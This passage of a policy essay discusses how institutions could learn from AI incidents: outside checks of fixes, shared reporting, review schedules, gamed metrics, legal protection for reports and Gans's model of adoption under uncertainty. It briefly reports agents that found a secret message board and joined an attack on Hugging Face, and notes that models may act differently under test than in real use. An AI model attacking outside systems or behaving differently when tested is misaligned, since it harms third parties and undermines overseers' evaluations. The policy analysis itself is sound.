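Waymo's school-bus update and the reforms at NHTSA's defects office both looked complete until outsiders checked them. NHTSA opens recall queries into only a few remedies. For severe AI failures, an outside check of the fix should be automatic.

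Testing a repair can be much faster for an AI model than for a car, because a tester can give the repaired model the same kind of task thousands of times without waiting for real use. The tester should write new variants of the task and keep them secret, or the developer could train the model to pass those particular tests.

Besides the registries, the Paragon Health Institute recommends periodically retesting AI devices on existing test data, which is cheap. But a retest can miss failures that arise only in real use, so the outside checker should also compare incident rates before and after the fix, once people have used the repaired version enough.

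### Lessons that reach other developers

OpenAI introduced parental controls more than 11 months after a lawsuit described a similar danger in Character.AI's product. Aviation has several ways to shorten this kind of delay, each with a drawback. At American Airlines, managers, the pilots' union and the FAA jointly review confidential reports. These reviewers know the airline and can change its training or procedures, but they see only that company's events. ASRS can find patterns that a single airline would see as isolated events, but it can't trace a problem to a particular airline because it removes airlines' names.

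British Airways built a reporting system for its own use, other airlines adopted the same design, and the airlines then began to pool their data. Frontier developers could start the same way, by agreeing on a common format for internal reports.

Cybersecurity offers another model. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disrupted much of the early internet. The US military's research agency and Carnegie Mellon University then set up a centre to coordinate responses. Gailmard and colleagues report that, more recently, the federal cybersecurity agency warned over 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, which led to fixes for more than 3 million vulnerabilities.

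Competition makes firms reluctant to share information about incidents, and the details of one attack can help other attackers. The Flight Safety Foundation observed in 1999 that airlines shared their results more often than their raw data, partly because they feared others would misuse the data. Lessons can also get lost within a single organisation. Tamuz describes hospital pharmacists who diligently recorded the prescribing errors they caught, but did not tell the junior doctors who had made them or the people training those doctors.

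### Scheduled reviews and published results

A definition of "reportable incident" written for chatbots may not suit agents that work unattended for days. Gailmard and colleagues suggest giving rules an expiry date, requiring periodic reviews or letting agencies update definitions themselves. California, for example, has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive data.

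A useful rule with an expiry date can lapse when legislators are busy or lobbyists are persuasive. A compulsory review that leaves the rule in force by default avoids this. The reviewer should publish how often each required item of information has contributed to an investigation, which NHTSA did not do for the crash reports it dropped in 2025.

The institution should also publish how long each stage of its work takes, including for cases still open, and how often failures recur after a remedy. Publishing the durations would take little work, since an agency already has the dates.

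The other requirements cost more. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief, argues that reporting systems don't necessarily need massive new spending or new agencies, because governments can start small and work with partners. This is plausible for collecting reports, especially if AI failures in medicine and aviation go through those fields' existing reporting systems, but less plausible for investigations and outside checks. FDA staff already skip many in-person checks of recalls because they lack time. Gailmard and colleagues, including those who wrote the brief, note that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in fiscal year 2024, while Amazon's investment in Anthropic alone came to $4 billion. An institution with that little money should probably check a few severe failures properly before it invites more reports than its staff can read.

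### Learning from events that happen once or never

An institution can't use trial and error to prevent a catastrophe too severe to allow even once. It also learns little from years without one. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the chance of a decade without one is about 90 percent. If the annual chance is 0.1 percent, the chance of a decade without one is 99 percent. A safe decade therefore barely helps distinguish the two risks, although one is ten times the other.

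*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses how organisations try to learn from rare events, either by experiencing them more richly or by simulating experience they haven't had. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) gives similar advice to airlines, which now have so few accidents that they would rarely learn if they relied on accidents alone. It suggests treating a single event as a detailed story instead of one data point.

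Both methods suit AI unusually well. Of the OpenAI agents that found the secret message board, about 500 stayed out of the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators can compare them with the agents that joined to learn what distinguished the two groups, so one incident provides hundreds of comparisons. They can also rerun saved copies of the agents in a secure environment, changing one condition at a time, to see how much worse the attack could have been.

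But investigators can explain a single event convincingly and still be wrong about its cause. A simulation includes only the dangers its designers thought of, and a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. These methods also need some smaller event or test failure to work from. If a disaster could happen without such a warning and leave no chance to recover, learning from incidents is the wrong defence, and developers would need to show beforehand that the danger is acceptably low.

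### Do fast responses make bad rules?

Most of the speed in these requirements comes from temporary restrictions, faster tests and earlier warnings to other developers. A permanent rule can wait until investigators have established the cause of an accident. Haste can produce bad rules, and an institution that put speed above everything else would probably write more of them.

Temporary measures may become permanent because nobody wants to take the blame for lifting them. Requiring fresh reasons at each renewal helps, as would limiting how many times a measure can be renewed without a finding from the independent investigator. A slow institution makes mistakes too, and may regulate a type of model that developers have already abandoned, at the same cost to firms and with little benefit to the public.

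### Gaming the measures

A regulator or developer judged by a published number has a reason to improve that number without learning any faster. For example, a regulator can shorten its investigations by opening them later or closing them before the cause is clear, and a developer can lower its repeat rate by defining repeats narrowly.

Wei and Heim give examples of firms exploiting the wording of reporting duties. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach laws, and companies then did not report thefts in which the key was also taken. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole. In NHTSA investigations, carmakers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled its vehicles for exactly the problem NHTSA had identified.

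Numbers can also be misleading when nobody is cheating. When ACSF's programme received fewer reports, the foundation cautioned that aviation might have become safer or employees might have reported less, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). The second explanation seemed more likely because reports to NASA remained high. Without the NASA reports, the fall would have been much harder to interpret.

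It helps to publish measures that are hard to improve together, such as speed and recurrence. A regulator that closes cases too early will look fast, but more failures will recur. The clock should start at the first complaint, even if the investigation opens later, and someone other than the developer should define what counts as a repeat. Random audits are also cheap. If 5 percent of closed cases should have stayed open, an auditor who re-examines 60 chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them.

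Even so, these measures are better for deciding where to look than for setting budgets or bonuses. ACSF similarly considers its own data good enough to show where risk is concentrated but not how much the risk has changed.

### Lawsuits

Fear of lawsuits discourages individuals as well as firms from reporting incidents. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which parties to a lawsuit obtain each other's documents. Firms may also keep fewer written records, which makes it harder for them and others to learn from incidents.

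Full immunity would go too far, because victims need evidence and the threat of penalties has benefits too. Identity-theft complaints fell by about 10 percent on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the requirement deterred careless practices. ASRS protects people who report near misses but excludes accidents. An AI law could adopt the same compromise, protecting reports of near misses and leaving incidents that harm people to the courts.

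A hard case remains when a firm reports a near miss, does nothing, and somebody is later hurt in the same way. The report would then be the best evidence that the firm knew of the danger. Protection should therefore lapse if the firm doesn't take reasonable steps after it reports. Some firms would report less than they would under full immunity, but they couldn't use a report to avoid liability for inaction.

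### Does delay slow down learning?

Caution can slow learning, because some harms appear only when people use a technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models this problem. A government chooses how widely people adopt AI in each of two periods, from not at all to fully. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. At the start, the government thinks the probability that AI is harmful is μ. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of adoption, so it rises from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

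If the government could not learn, it would adopt AI only when μ is below b/d. Suppose instead that it can learn from use and withdraw AI completely after discovering harm. The expected value of full adoption in the first period is then

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

where δ is the weight that the government gives to the second period. The last term is the later benefit if AI proves harmless. If it proves harmful, the government withdraws it and the second period is worth nothing. Full adoption is worthwhile when

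μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

(Gans's January 2024 manuscript has d − δb in the denominator, but the expected value above gives d + δb.)

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the highest acceptable probability of harm rises from 25 to 39 percent. The government accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is safe. If it can't reverse adoption, a partial rollout is sometimes best, because the government can learn from it while limiting the damage that will continue. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period, calculated from the model's payoffs with the same numbers.

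| Believed probability of harm | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result depends on learning about harm from use. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, wider adoption adds no information, and Gans finds that the prospect of learning either leaves first-period adoption unchanged or favours delay. In practice, laboratories can test whether an agent breaks out of its environment, but they are much worse at showing how years of talking to a chatbot affect a teenager.

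The model also assumes that the government stops the harm as soon as the second period begins. If it took half of that period to act, the highest acceptable probability in the example would fall from 39 to about 30 percent. If it took the whole period, the figure would fall to 25 percent, the same as with no learning. The case for rapid adoption therefore depends on how quickly the responsible institution acts on evidence of harm. Businesses that have rebuilt their work around one AI model may also find it hard to withdraw. Gans suggests funding several kinds of AI design so that a regulator can steer these businesses towards a safer alternative.

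Catastrophes don't fit the model, because it makes damage proportional to adoption. A single copy of a dangerous AI system might be enough to cause a disaster, in which case a small rollout would offer little protection. Gans mostly has more familiar harms in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats.

Even for familiar harms, learning doesn't keep growing in proportion to use. Suppose a model causes a certain harm once in every 10,000 uses. If the developer detects every case, it has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one within 30,000 uses. If users report only one case in 100, the same chance requires 3 million uses. Better reporting can therefore let developers learn as much from far fewer uses. A developer with good monitoring could find most of the common failures by releasing a model to a small group first, though rarer ones would still appear only after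 a wider release.
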